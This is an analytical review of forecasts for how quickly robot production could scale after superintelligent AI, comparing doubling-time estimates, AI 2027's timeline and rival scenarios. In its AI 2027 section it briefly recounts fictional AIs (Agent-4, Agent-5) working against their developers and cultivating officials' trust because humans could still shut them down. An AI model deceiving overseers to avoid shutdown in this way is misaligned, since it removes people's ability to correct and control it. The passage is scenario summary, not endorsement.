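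The simple ratio also slightly overstates the doubling time, because new machines could start making other machines before the whole stock had doubled. With continuous reinvestment, the same figures give a doubling time of about 1.4 years. Wear would lengthen this, since some output must replace old equipment.

The other method assumes that humanoid robots suddenly become available, match human dexterity and cost $100,000 each. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot would work three times as many hours and, under good direction, be twice as productive per hour. Its work would therefore be worth $240,000 a year, enough to cover its purchase price in five months.

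Davidson and Hadshar consider this too fast, for the reason Shulman gave. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and rapid growth means paying for whole factories at once. If companies spread that cost over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the factory cost in each robot's price by ten, while doubling every two years multiplies it by five. Building factories faster also costs more. A factory now takes one or two years to build, and doubling in five months would require new ones within weeks. They think these penalties become small at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking, which they assume is half the cost of a robot, lowers the estimate to about a year or less.

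They give this method less weight. Like Shulman's payback calculation, it has the weakness of valuing a robot's work at today's wages. They put the doubling time at about a year in the main text, but at "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix. Recent experience fits the slower estimate better. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years at their fastest.

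Neither method fully covers the supply chain. A manufacturer's capital excludes the mines, power stations and railways that serve it, which would also have to grow. To address this, Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others, how much equipment it needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. From these he calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. He also finds a doubling time of about a year, which makes the figure considerably more credible as a physical limit for current technology. In the third part of the series, he allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for older production methods that need more labour but less capital, and gets a doubling time of four to eight months.

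Industry averages can hide one product whose output is hard to increase. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that output of advanced computer chips would be the hardest to double every year. They thought this was unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth, but wanted someone to analyse it properly.

### Why the doublings might get faster

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper to build with experience, so the doubling time would shorten rather than stay constant. They reason that if a robot costs half as much to build, a given stock of robots can reproduce twice as fast.

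Forethought looks at how many times production must double before costs halve. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 in the whole economy. ARK Invest, an investment firm, gives a figure of 1 for robots but does not publish its data. Forethought settles on 1 to 5 doublings. Todd's 20% learning rate implies about 3.

If d is the number of doublings needed to halve the cost, then after n doublings:

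doubling time = initial doubling time / 2^(n/d)

Starting from one year, the time needed for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth, would be:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years |

Learning by experience can shorten a long expansion by half or more, but it shortens the first doubling or two much less. Those early doublings matter most if converted car plants have already supplied the initial jump in output.

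The data are rough. In the table's most extreme entry, for Moore's law, chip costs halve after only 0.2 doublings. A commenter pointed out that this would mean costs fall 97% with every doubling, far more than the usual estimate of 20% to 30%. A footnote attributes some of the difference to the source of the 0.2 figure, which measures research spending instead of units produced. The authors treat Moore's law as an outlier, so correcting it would not change their range.

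Another commenter argued that superintelligences would learn more from each robot they built, so their cost curve would be steeper. An author replied that the gain would probably be one-off. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, the doubling time might fall to a month at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but growth would then follow the same pattern as before. The author later accepted that better research methods could also make the curve steeper.

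Shulman and Forethought both use biology to estimate an upper limit on speed. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, and Shulman noted that the fastest cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day. Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare robots to animals with brains, since a machine that rebuilds an economy has to follow complicated instructions. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

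To check whether robots could multiply that fast before the planet filled up, they assume that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powers robots using 100 watts each. That would support 100 trillion robots, about a billion times as many as companies had ever built. If the doubling time shrinks tenfold for every thousandfold increase in numbers, it falls from a year to several hours by the end. With the slowest learning rate it falls to a few days, and with the fastest to less than a second. This range mostly shows how little such a long extrapolation can establish. They add that one type of equipment that is hard to scale up could hold back everything else. The estimate for billionfold growth has no bearing on whether car plants can make a million robots a month.

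### Materials, energy and the share of output reinvested

Critics of Forethought's note focused on raw materials. One said that opening a mine takes, on average, more than a decade of exploration and studies, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. Rising interest rates would also make mines harder to finance. An author answered that the capital calculation already includes resources, because the value industry adds could take the form of newly mined metal. Permits also cause some of the delay, and crews could work day and night. Even with a three-year construction time, the economy could double faster than every three years, since builders could open eight times as many mines in each cycle while robots doubled annually.

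That reply works for growth already under way. In the first three years, though, the metal has to come from mines that already exist or whose construction began before the boom. This is a mild constraint on early robot production, since twelve million 80 kg robots weigh about a million tonnes, less than 1% of the weight of the cars made in a year. Making a billion robots a year would be much harder. Todd had seen a suggestion that it would need ten times the world's current lithium production, and a commenter expected shortages of neodymium, a rare-earth metal used in magnets.

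Energy sets a clearer limit on self-reproducing factories. A commenter cited studies finding that wind turbines take about half a year, in one Brazilian study, to generate the energy used to make them, and that solar panels take between one and four years. A factory powered only by panels it had made could not double faster than that. Other readers replied that this limit reflects present technology, since duckweed runs on sunlight and doubles in days. A doubling time of a few months therefore requires either better energy technology or power from the existing grid. The grid could support the early stages. At Todd's figure of 300 watts each, 12 million robots would draw 3.6 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. Ten billion would use most of the electricity the world now generates, not counting the factories or the chips that run the AI.

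The largest correction came from a Forethought author. Replying to a reader who found the note too cautious, the author pointed out that its calculation assumes 100% reinvestment. People now consume about 80% of what the economy produces and invest 20%. If that continued, robots would double five times more slowly, so a doubling calculated to take one year would take five. Binder's Von Neumann rate also assumes full reinvestment. A small robot industry could escape this limit by attracting investment from the rest of the economy. At Todd's price of $10,000 each, 12 million robots would cost $120 billion. The limit would return once robots made up a large part of the economy, because further growth would then require people to give up consumption on a scale that few governments have ever imposed.

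Political choices appear in these estimates mainly as caveats. Todd mentions that a backlash could keep robots out of many jobs. Davidson and Hadshar say that people may decide against rapid expansion, and one of them confirmed in the comments that they left human bottlenecks out of the calculation for simplicity. In January 2026, Davidson returned to the subject with Will MacAskill in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, the limits from natural resources, and whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage, so that a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. If so, the lag could be shorter in a country that was behind in AI but more willing to build.

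Binder goes further in Forethought's July 2026 episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, finding roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. He also argues that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back. The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with him on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder showed that an industrial explosion is possible but said very little about how likely it is.

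## AI 2027: a million robots a month within a year of superintelligence

*AI 2027* puts dates on much the same reasoning that Shulman, Todd and Forethought used. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, to October 2027, when its researchers suspect that their best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a more capable and equally untrustworthy successor, Agent-5. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of safer models. Robot production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028 in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, production should reach that rate about six months sooner, even though superintelligence arrives four months later.

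### The dates in both endings

| Milestone | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| Robot design at superhuman speed | No date | February 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | 2028, no month | Announced February 2028, running by May |
| Robots match human dexterity for most movements | No date | May 2028 |
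| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |

The special economic zones are areas where governments waive the usual regulations and AI systems plan the new factories.

The slowdown ending loses its superhuman AI researchers for a while. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, while its first replacement, Safer-1, manages 20-fold. Safer-2 roughly matches the October version of Agent-4 by January 2028, which gives a second possible starting point for the lag. If "mid-2028" means June or July, the lags are:

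| Clock starts at | Race ending: a million a month | Slowdown ending: human dexterity | Slowdown ending: a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First superhuman AI researcher, August 2027 | 16 months | 9 months | 10 to 11 months |
| Safer-2, January 2028 | – | 4 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Start of robot design, February 2028 | – | 3 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 12 months | 1 month | 2 to 3 months |

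The lag of two to three months from superintelligence is misleading, because OpenBrain starts work on the robots two months before superintelligence arrives. It uses Safer-3, which already beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The figure of a million robots a month is only a projection made in February. AI 2027 later describes continued exponential growth in robots and factories, but never confirms the figure.

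The race ending takes longer mainly for political reasons. Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed because humans could still shut it down, so it spends its first months winning officials' trust. By mid-2028, its copies have been thinking at 200 times human speed for half a year, which amounts to about a century of thinking. The special economic zones appear in the story only after that. If they open around the middle of the year, the physical work takes about six months, slightly longer than the four to five months in the slowdown ending. Both endings therefore depend on a similar claim that, with superhuman AI in charge and governments willing, industry could go from today's factories to a million robots a month in about half a year.

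### From 100,000 robots a month to a million

In the slowdown ending, the President decides in February 2028 to outbuild China, and OpenBrain begins buying car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so *AI 2027* estimates that converting 10% of its car plants might produce 100,000 robots a month, one for every car those plants used to make. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion in the story, so it could pay for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares, and their owners are eager for a partnership.

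The projection of a million a month follows almost immediately. It is ten times larger, and no calculation connects the two figures.

Robots are much lighter than cars, which could explain some or all of the difference. At Todd's figure of 1,500 kg per car, the converted plants used to produce 150,000 tonnes of cars a month. Spread over a million robots, that is 150 kg each, more than enough for an 80 kg humanoid. But Todd also assumed that conversion would halve capacity, which would leave 75 kg each, slightly less than one humanoid. Even with no loss, only about 5% of the million robots could weigh as much as a car if the rest were humanoids.

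OpenBrain could also convert more plants. At one robot per car, making a million a month would require every car factory in the United States, or about 13% of the world's. In the story, factories around the world are running day and night by June, so production may well have spread beyond the first 10%. Longer hours would add much less, since a plant that already runs two eight-hour shifts can increase its output by at most half.

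Robots building robots could not close the tenfold gap in time, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or more than three years at the scenario's doubling time of about a year.

The easiest explanation for the figure is that it covers much more than humanoids. A footnote describes the million as the total for all the new kinds of robot, and the main text lists general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Many of the robots in the May chapter can't move around, and AI 2027 says they are better described as machine tools or laboratory equipment, such as metal 3D printers far more precise than today's. Others in that chapter are drones and missiles.

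With a definition this broad, the United States could reach a million robots a month by fitting a working self-driving system to every new car. If only a tenth of the machines were humanoids, that would be 100,000 humanoids a month, the same as in the original calculation. Because the million is not a count of artificial workers, it can't be compared directly with Todd's billion humanoids a year or with the robots Timothy B. Lee has in mind.

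The broad definition makes sense for the scenario's purpose, because a new factory needs machine tools as well as labour, and a better machine tool could speed up growth more than extra labour would. But the definition also weakens the comparison with car plants. Carmakers mostly buy their machine tools from specialist firms, so a car factory is less obviously suited to making them than to making humanoids or vehicles.

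### Three months to a dexterous robot

In the slowdown ending, robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement by May 2028, three months after the AIs begin designing them. They also pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, which requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the sum set out at the start, learning, design and testing together take no more than three months.

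In a footnote, AI 2027 accepts that the robots will still need practice and real-world experiments, but expects superhuman designers to need much less of both than human experts would. It assumes excellent simulations and good sim-to-real transfer, which means training a robot's control software in simulation and then using it on a physical machine. It also assumes that by 2027 Tesla and other companies will have built large fleets of robots and factories to make them, and that these fleets will supply more data than developers have ever had.

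This last assumption is about ordinary human engineering before superintelligence, so people will be able to check it soon. Denain and Rivière estimate that 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025, which is a small base to start from.

Large AIs in data centres control the robots over the internet, and smaller models inside the robots take over when the connection fails. This makes the robots easier to design, since they don't have to run a superintelligence on board. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expected superintelligences to learn to control even a prototype such as Tesla's Optimus extremely quickly, because he defines superintelligence as needing no more data than a person does. He thought producing enough robots would be harder.

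The scenario seems to have enough AI for this. In February, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 think at 75 times human speed, equivalent to 30 million people thinking at normal speed. That would be enough to give every worker in a very large industry a personal instructor and still control the robots built in the first few months, though copies doing this would have less time for AI research.

Kokotajlo's argument about learning is reasonable for a robot body that already works, but it doesn't address Lee's doubts about hands and durability. If dexterous robots come three months after the first designs, and mass production a month or two later, factories would be making the robots in very large numbers before anyone could have watched one work for even half a year. The AIs would have to predict wear and breakdowns from simulation and short tests, or accept that many of the first robots would soon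 need replacing. Kokotajlo has elsewhere accepted robots that wear out within a year, so he might choose the second option.

### Converting factories five times faster than in wartime

Like Todd, AI 2027 compares the build-up with the conversion of car plants in the Second World War. Its scenario has the build-up happening about five times faster, which it calls a reasonable but very uncertain guess for a process run by a million superintelligences.

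In AI 2027, most of the speedup comes from better coordination. AIs phone every supplier and possible supplier to track the parts that a factory needs or might need. They coach each worker through a camera, much as in Shulman's and Forethought's accounts. AI 2027 also mentions a data centre that Elon Musk reportedly built in about a tenth of the usual time but, out of caution about that figure, does not base its forecast on it.

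Kokotajlo explained the number five to 80,000 Hours. He started from how quickly economies have changed when governments badly wanted them to. He then argued that the best managers are far better than very good ones, who are well ahead of average ones. This spread suggests that people are not close to the limit of what management can achieve, because the best would then be bunched together just below it. He suggested that Musk might build things twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Together these make a factor of four, which he rounded to "maybe five".

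The argument gives a good reason to expect some speed-up, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the wartime programmes already had exceptional managers. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, lists talented leadership among the reasons Ford's Willow Run bomber plant grew so fast, so the wartime figures may already include some of the first factor of two.

The other is that management can shorten only part of the work. If some share of the original time is fixed, the overall gain is:

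overall speed-up = 1 / (fixed share + (1 – fixed share) / speed-up of everything else)

A fivefold speed-up would require the steps that better management can't shorten to take up at most 20% of the original time, even if AI made everything else instantaneous. For a conversion that once took three years, those steps would have to fit into about seven months. One essential machine with a delivery time of a year would limit the speed-up to threefold.

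AI managers could avoid some of these delays by designing robots around the machines that car plants already own, buying used equipment, or finding out which of a supplier's other customers could wait. The time saved would depend on how much of a normal delivery time is queueing and how much is manufacturing, and AI 2027 doesn't estimate either.

The factor of five also doesn't match all the dates. At that speed, the slowdown ending's four to five months correspond to a wartime conversion of 20 to 25 months. But Alexander uses three years, from the government's request to Willow Run's peak of a bomber an hour. Compared with those three years, the slowdown ending is seven to nine times faster, while the race ending, which takes a full year from superintelligence, is three times faster. Alexander describes the scenario's claim as the threefold speedup, doing in one year what 1940s bureaucrats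 did in three.

### A car factory's weight in cars

Conversion provides the first large batch of robots. To estimate how fast robots and factories could multiply after that, AI 2027 uses the time a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars.

Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The authors could not look up the factory's weight, so they compare it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor space. The factory has 4.5 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, it would weigh:

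365,000 × 4.5 / 2.77 ≈ 593,000 tons

At that weight, the factory would produce its own weight in cars in a little under five months. AI 2027 claims only that this takes less than a year, which leaves a wide margin. It argues that a skyscraper should weigh more per square foot than a factory because it needs stronger supports. Heavy presses and thick foundations could make a factory heavier than AI 2027 expects, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

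The bigger problem is again that the calculation leaves out the supply chain. An independent robot economy would also have to copy the mines, steelworks and parts factories. If these weighed twice as much as the assembly plant, the doubling time would triple to about 14 months. A ton of precise machinery is also harder to make than a ton of car. The calculation is best treated as a rough check that a doubling time near a year is possible. Forethought's estimate, based on the value of factories and their output, gives a similar figure and is a better foundation.

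AI 2027 expects growth to be faster than this at first, while the robot economy is small enough for the human economy to supply it. In its scenario, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32-fold, over a few years. An economy that started out doubling every 20 years would then double every seven to eight months.

This growth rate is too slow to explain how the story ends. If production started at a million a month in December 2028 and doubled every seven to eight months, factories would have made about 30 million more robots by early 2030. By then, in the race ending, robots and their factories fill the economic zones and large parts of the ocean. Some of the machines could be enormous, but the passage makes more sense if the doubling time has fallen much further. Like Shulman and Forethought, AI 2027 uses comparisons with living things to allow for faster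 doubling, but it doesn't say when the robot economy would start to double in weeks or hours. Its forecast for 2028 is therefore much more specific than its forecast for 2030.

### Objections and replies

Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says on Astral Codex Ten that he is sceptical of such fast automation, although he thinks the other forecasters have done their research and that he can object only on "vague heuristics". He finds the supporting conditions easier to believe. Investors would pay for a superintelligence's plans, and in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. He thinks governments would cooperate because a country that delayed for more than a year or two would fall far behind a rival growing at 50% a year. He adds that the first factories would be ordinary car plants in places like Detroit, with human workers, so the special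 zones might begin as a few city blocks.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, questioned whether anyone would do this, since companies today leave plenty of profitable things undone, and lobbying, regulation and slow adoption delay most new technologies. Kokotajlo agreed that such obstacles would slow the build-up "enormously", and said this was why it takes a whole year. He argued that wartime economies faced and overcame the same obstacles, so the historical figures already include the delays. He expected fear of a rival's robot army to motivate people as war did, and thought investors who had already made a fortune from superintelligence would be keen to pay for robots in any case.

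That answer works only if governments are as determined as they were in wartime, which the slowdown ending makes less certain. While OpenBrain is converting its factories, most of the public wants AI development to stop, the company's net approval is about –20%, and a presidential election is months away. The government doesn't announce superhuman AI until May, so it would have to give an unpopular company a wartime level of support before telling voters why.

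Kokotajlo also offered recent examples of rapid growth. Ukraine makes several million drones a year, and he guessed that it made only a few hundred a year when the war began. The computing power that AI companies use for training has grown about threefold a year without any war. Drone production grew at a pace closer to that of robot production in the scenario, but drones are small and simple. At threefold a year, a tenfold increase would take about two years, but it happens within months in the slowdown ending.

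Other critics have suggested that some mineral, such as lithium, would run short. Kokotajlo said he had looked into several of these claims and found that none came close to changing the scenario, but he could not remember which minerals they were, so his answer is hard to check. He said a specific shortage that even a superintelligence could not get around would change his mind, but a general feeling that things take time would not.

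A critic in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, on LessWrong, thinks the scenario relies too heavily on humanoids, since the world already has billions of human-shaped workers. Kokotajlo largely agrees about the early months. In his interview, he expected companies to hire millions of unskilled people first, with workers coached by phone. He added that the plan includes mining machines, vehicles and factory equipment as well as humanoids. If people can do most of the manual work at first, industry could grow quickly with few humanoids, and companies would have less reason to rush them into production. It could then take longer to reach a million useful humanoids a month than to reach an industrial boom.

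Another critique, *Some quick thoughts AI 2027*, finds the robot economy too conventional. It calls human-sized robots building factories for more human-sized robots a respectable idea that is fun to model, but probably wrong. A reader replied that respectability is useful, since many people would dismiss a story about nanotechnology. The scenario's appendix allows for a less conventional economy, suggesting that it might one day resemble a new kind of algae, doubling twice a day. Such technology would matter more for growth after 2028 than for the first million robots a month, which come from existing factories.

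Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or more humanoids, the estimate furthest from the scenario's. If production passed a million a month in December 2028 and then doubled every seven to eight months, the total would reach 100 million in early 2031, less than three years after the first dexterous robot. Part of the difference arises because the scenario also counts vehicles and machine tools, and part because Lee requires the robots to be cheap and easy to repair. Most of it comes from the scenario's assumption that superintelligent managers can make factories expand several times faster than people can.

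### What the authors have revised

The authors have changed their dates for advanced AI several times since publication. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 while he was writing the scenario and to 2029 by the time he spoke to 80,000 Hours. In that interview he kept and defended both the year-long build-up and the fivefold speed-up, though he said the real process could be faster or slower.

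The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It comes before the superhuman AI researcher, and the lag to capable robots could also be measured from it.

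The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly further. Using measures such as how much AI speeds up coding, the team judged that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. They calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. Their discussion of the results also covers security, public attention and China's AI programme, but not robots, so it doesn't test the scenario's estimate of the lag.

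In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month 21 months after the superhuman coder of March 2027, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. If that lag stayed the same, Kokotajlo's revised median of mid-2028 for the automated coder would put a million robots a month in early 2030. If the whole story instead ran at 75% of its original speed, the lag would be 28 months, and an automated coder in mid-2027 would lead to a million robots a month in late 2029. Both dates are rough calculations that Kokotajlo and his coauthors have not published.

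Their model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI after researchers find a better method, which makes the takeoff somewhat slower. A longer gap between superhuman AI researchers and superintelligence would lengthen any robot lag measured from the arrival of those AI researchers. The lag measured from superintelligence would stay the same, unless people used the extra time to start on robots early, as they do in the slowdown ending.

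Lifland, by contrast, expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because AI will also automate hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. In *AI 2027* the outside world has barely changed when superintelligence arrives. If Lifland is right, some of the work on robots and factories would come before superintelligence, and the lag after it would be shorter.

Brendan, a third forecaster on the team, suggests there may be unknown steps that have to happen one after another. To allow for them, a quarter of his simulations require at least six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. He thinks such steps matter mostly for very short takeoffs. This caution seems even more appropriate for robots, which need deliveries and physical tests as well as research, and it casts the most doubt on the slowdown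 ending's four to five months.

The newer forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention. The one-year lag in the race ending includes several months in which Agent-5 wins people's trust. Adding that lag to one of the newer AI dates therefore puts some political delay into a forecast that assumes none.

The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, doesn't replace the earlier robot dates. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal for what governments should do and doesn't expect it to happen by default. His last detailed public defence of the one-year lag is therefore still the 2025 interview. If superintelligence arrives later, that lag could be easier to achieve, because human engineers would have more time to improve robots and build up the fleets that the original scenario relies on.

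## Scenarios that put robots later or on a separate path

*AI 2027* puts superhuman AI researchers first, with production reaching a million robots a month within a year of superintelligence. Some forecasters who expect robots later accept a similar date for AI researchers but predict a longer lag, because they think it will still take years to collect data, build factories and find customers. Others expect robots to improve before AI researchers or alongside them. A forecaster's date for robots doesn't show which view they hold, since capable robots in 2034 would come six years after superhuman AI researchers if those arrived in 2028, but two years before them if they arrived in 2036.

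### Robots that learn one job at a time

*Android Dreams* (2025) puts widespread robots before superintelligence. Its author, who had worked at Tesla's Optimus project and the company Dyna Robotics, took inspiration from *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* but puts the era of superintelligence after 2045, by which time AI-controlled robots make up half of the world's GDP. The author's announcement, quoted in *AI for robots future predictions*, also includes "EGI", or embodied general intelligence, by 2031 and more robots than humans by 2045.

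Like Aschenbrenner, *Android Dreams* says the main problem is a shortage of data. The largest collection of recorded robot actions is less than 0.01% of the size of a leading language model's training data. Trial and error can't easily fill the gap, because a physical robot is far too slow to make the billions of attempts that a model can make at maths problems. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to find a way round the shortage, whereas in *Android Dreams* companies get the data by putting robots to work.

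A fictional start-up, Waytek, begins by recording people as they operate robots by remote control. Its robots start sorting packages in 2026 at 80% of human performance, and they reach 95% of human speed as they send back more data. Each new job takes months of recording and adjustment, and fitting robots into a customer's operations takes as long as solving the AI problem. By 2030 Waytek has a little over 100,000 robots at work. The author estimates that reaching general ability by this method would take more than ten years and tens of billions of dollars.

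A rival, Noumena, films people doing their ordinary jobs. It uses two to four $75 cameras instead of a $5,000 exoskeleton, and its videos cover harder work such as manufacturing, farming and construction. Noumena still has to collect new data for every job. General robots arrive only when an AI company learns to extract a robot's movements from models that generate video. That company's first such system matches an average person at most tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. The essay uses "EGI" both for this system and for later robots that outperform people, but the 2031 date fits the earlier system better.

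The lag in this forecast is shorter than its late dates suggest. The AI company removes the last obstacle to human-level AI on a computer in 2029, and robots that match an average person arrive about two years later. That gap is within the few years Aschenbrenner allows between AGI and robots. The robots arrive at least 14 years before superintelligence.

The scenario gives no exact date for mass production, but at some point after 2031, Chinese companies make millions of humanoids a week. For robots to outnumber about nine billion humans by 2045, production would have to average more than 50 million a month from 2031, even if none wore out. Production must therefore pass a million a month well before 2045, though many of those robots could be simple arms on wheels.

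According to *Android Dreams*, robot learning does not have to wait for AI to take over AI research. The paper is also more cautious about robots building robots. The author expects this loop to take hold 10 to 15 years after 2025, because factory design, conventional machinery and above all raw materials will hold it back even once robots can do the manual work.

The weakest part of the forecast is the 16 years between human-level AI and superintelligence. As Aschenbrenner argues, an AI with all the abilities of a human at a computer should be able to do an AI researcher's job, but the essay doesn't explain why such AIs don't speed up progress in the 2030s. Kokotajlo could accept the forecast up to 2029 and then add automated researchers. They would start with a huge library of video and a large working fleet, as in *AI 2027*. This would bring mass production forward but wouldn't remove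 the shortage of raw materials.

### Superhuman research and six more years

In L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025), AI research takes off at about the time *AI 2027* expects, but robots follow much more slowly. The AI company Anthropic has AIs that are superhuman at coding, maths and AI research in 2028. Humanoids are then still clunky and cost more than $50,000 each. The scenario continues:

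| Year | Robots in Rudolf's scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household humanoids |
| 2031 | OpenAI's shipments reach a rate of a million a year, and other makers sell several million general-purpose robots |
| 2033 | Companies ship 40 million humanoids, which do the work of about 80 million people |
| 2034 | Robots can in principle do all construction, farm, assembly-line and plumbing work |
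| 2035 | Robots do the work of about a billion people |

Robot output grows about fourfold a year in the early 2030s and reaches 40 million in 2033, which implies that it would pass a million a month in the second half of 2032. That is a little over four years after superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2028, while robots that can do most manual trades arrive about six years after them. Mass production comes first in this scenario because companies sell millions of robots that can do only some jobs.

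Both lags might be shorter if measured from a stricter starting point. Rudolf's AIs of 2028 are vastly superhuman at short tasks but lack superhuman "research taste", or judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Humans still set research agendas around 2030, although OpenAI has got rid of almost all its staff. If an AI that beats the best researchers at everything arrived in 2031, the lag to the manual trades would be only three years.

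Rudolf attributes the delay mainly to the need for data, which companies have to collect by placing robots in many different homes and workplaces. In the scenario, training in simulation helps but doesn't transform the field. AI does the programming and much of the design, but progress is only about twice as fast as it would be without AI, so the six years from 2028 to 2034 produce 12 years of ordinary progress. If Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up for AI algorithms applied to all of this work, the same progress would take a little over 14 months.

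The comparison favors the short-lag case, because Rudolf's figure covers robot fleets and factories as well as software. Still, most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from different assumptions about how much real-world practice robots would still need with better AI. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to learn from no more data than a person needs. In Rudolf's scenario, the robotics industry looks for a way to make machines learn as efficiently as human brains and finds several partial solutions. If AI researchers found a complete solution in 2029, much of the delay would disappear.

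One LessWrong commenter on Rudolf's scenario accepted that AI research would have to wait for experiments that use a lot of computing power, but still calculated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the stage Rudolf describes in 2027 and 2028. Another objection was that AI progress seems to slow mysteriously around 2030. Rudolf replied that it doesn't slow, but that by then "basically nothing is bottlenecked by raw intelligence anymore". On this view, robot production is by then limited by things other than intelligence, so a smarter AI adds little to it.

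The claim is more convincing for raw materials than for factories. Rudolf points out that nobody can instantly create huge robot factories "from scratch", but Todd and Kokotajlo would start with car plants. On Todd's most cautious figures, making 40 million robots a year would take about a tenth of the world's car-making capacity. An advocate of a short lag could argue that Rudolf's output for 2033 was possible years earlier if a good enough robot existed, which again depends on data.

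Astral Codex Ten, in a passage preserved in the wiki entry *L Rudolf L*, called Rudolf's scenario an "extremely slow takeoff". That description fits the early 2030s better than the period from 2035 to 2040, when robot labour grows from the equivalent of a billion people to 4.5 trillion, doubling about every five months. In *AI 2027*, the whole economy doubles every seven to eight months after a few years. The two measures differ, since Rudolf's counts better robots as well as more of them, but his robot economy still grows quickly after 2035.

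### Erdil's long road to full automation

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, doubts that AI research will take off so suddenly. In a November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

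They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Each improvement helps them use those resources more efficiently and make further improvements, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to conclude that this is likely. If he is right, further progress needs more chips and more real-world data, so AI research can't get far ahead of the physical economy.

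Erdil used to be more doubtful. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a listing for an earlier interview, attributes "2045+ timelines" to him. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account of another conversation, reports that Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. It attributes the difference to agency, the ability to pursue goals independently, which Erdil considered much harder for AI than specialised skills. These forecasts concern different milestones, so comparing them with 2040 shows only roughly how far his views have moved.

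Erdil's forecast mostly delays the arrival of superhuman AI researchers, and its median of 2040 for full automation doesn't by itself imply a long lag between them and capable robots. If agency is the hard part, it could hold back AI researchers and robots together, because a machine needs it both to run a long research project and to finish a job on a building site when something goes wrong. Full automation also means much more than a robot that can staff a factory, so if superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2037 and full automation in 2040, the lag to capable robots would be three years at most.

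He also thinks that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Some useful robot skills would therefore arrive well before the date by which he expects full automation, and probably before superhuman AI researchers too.

Kokotajlo replied in the discussion that companies would probably automate AI research fully by 2029, and were slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027. He expected weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" after that. He could make the same reply to Rudolf, and it depends on the feedback loop that Erdil doubts.

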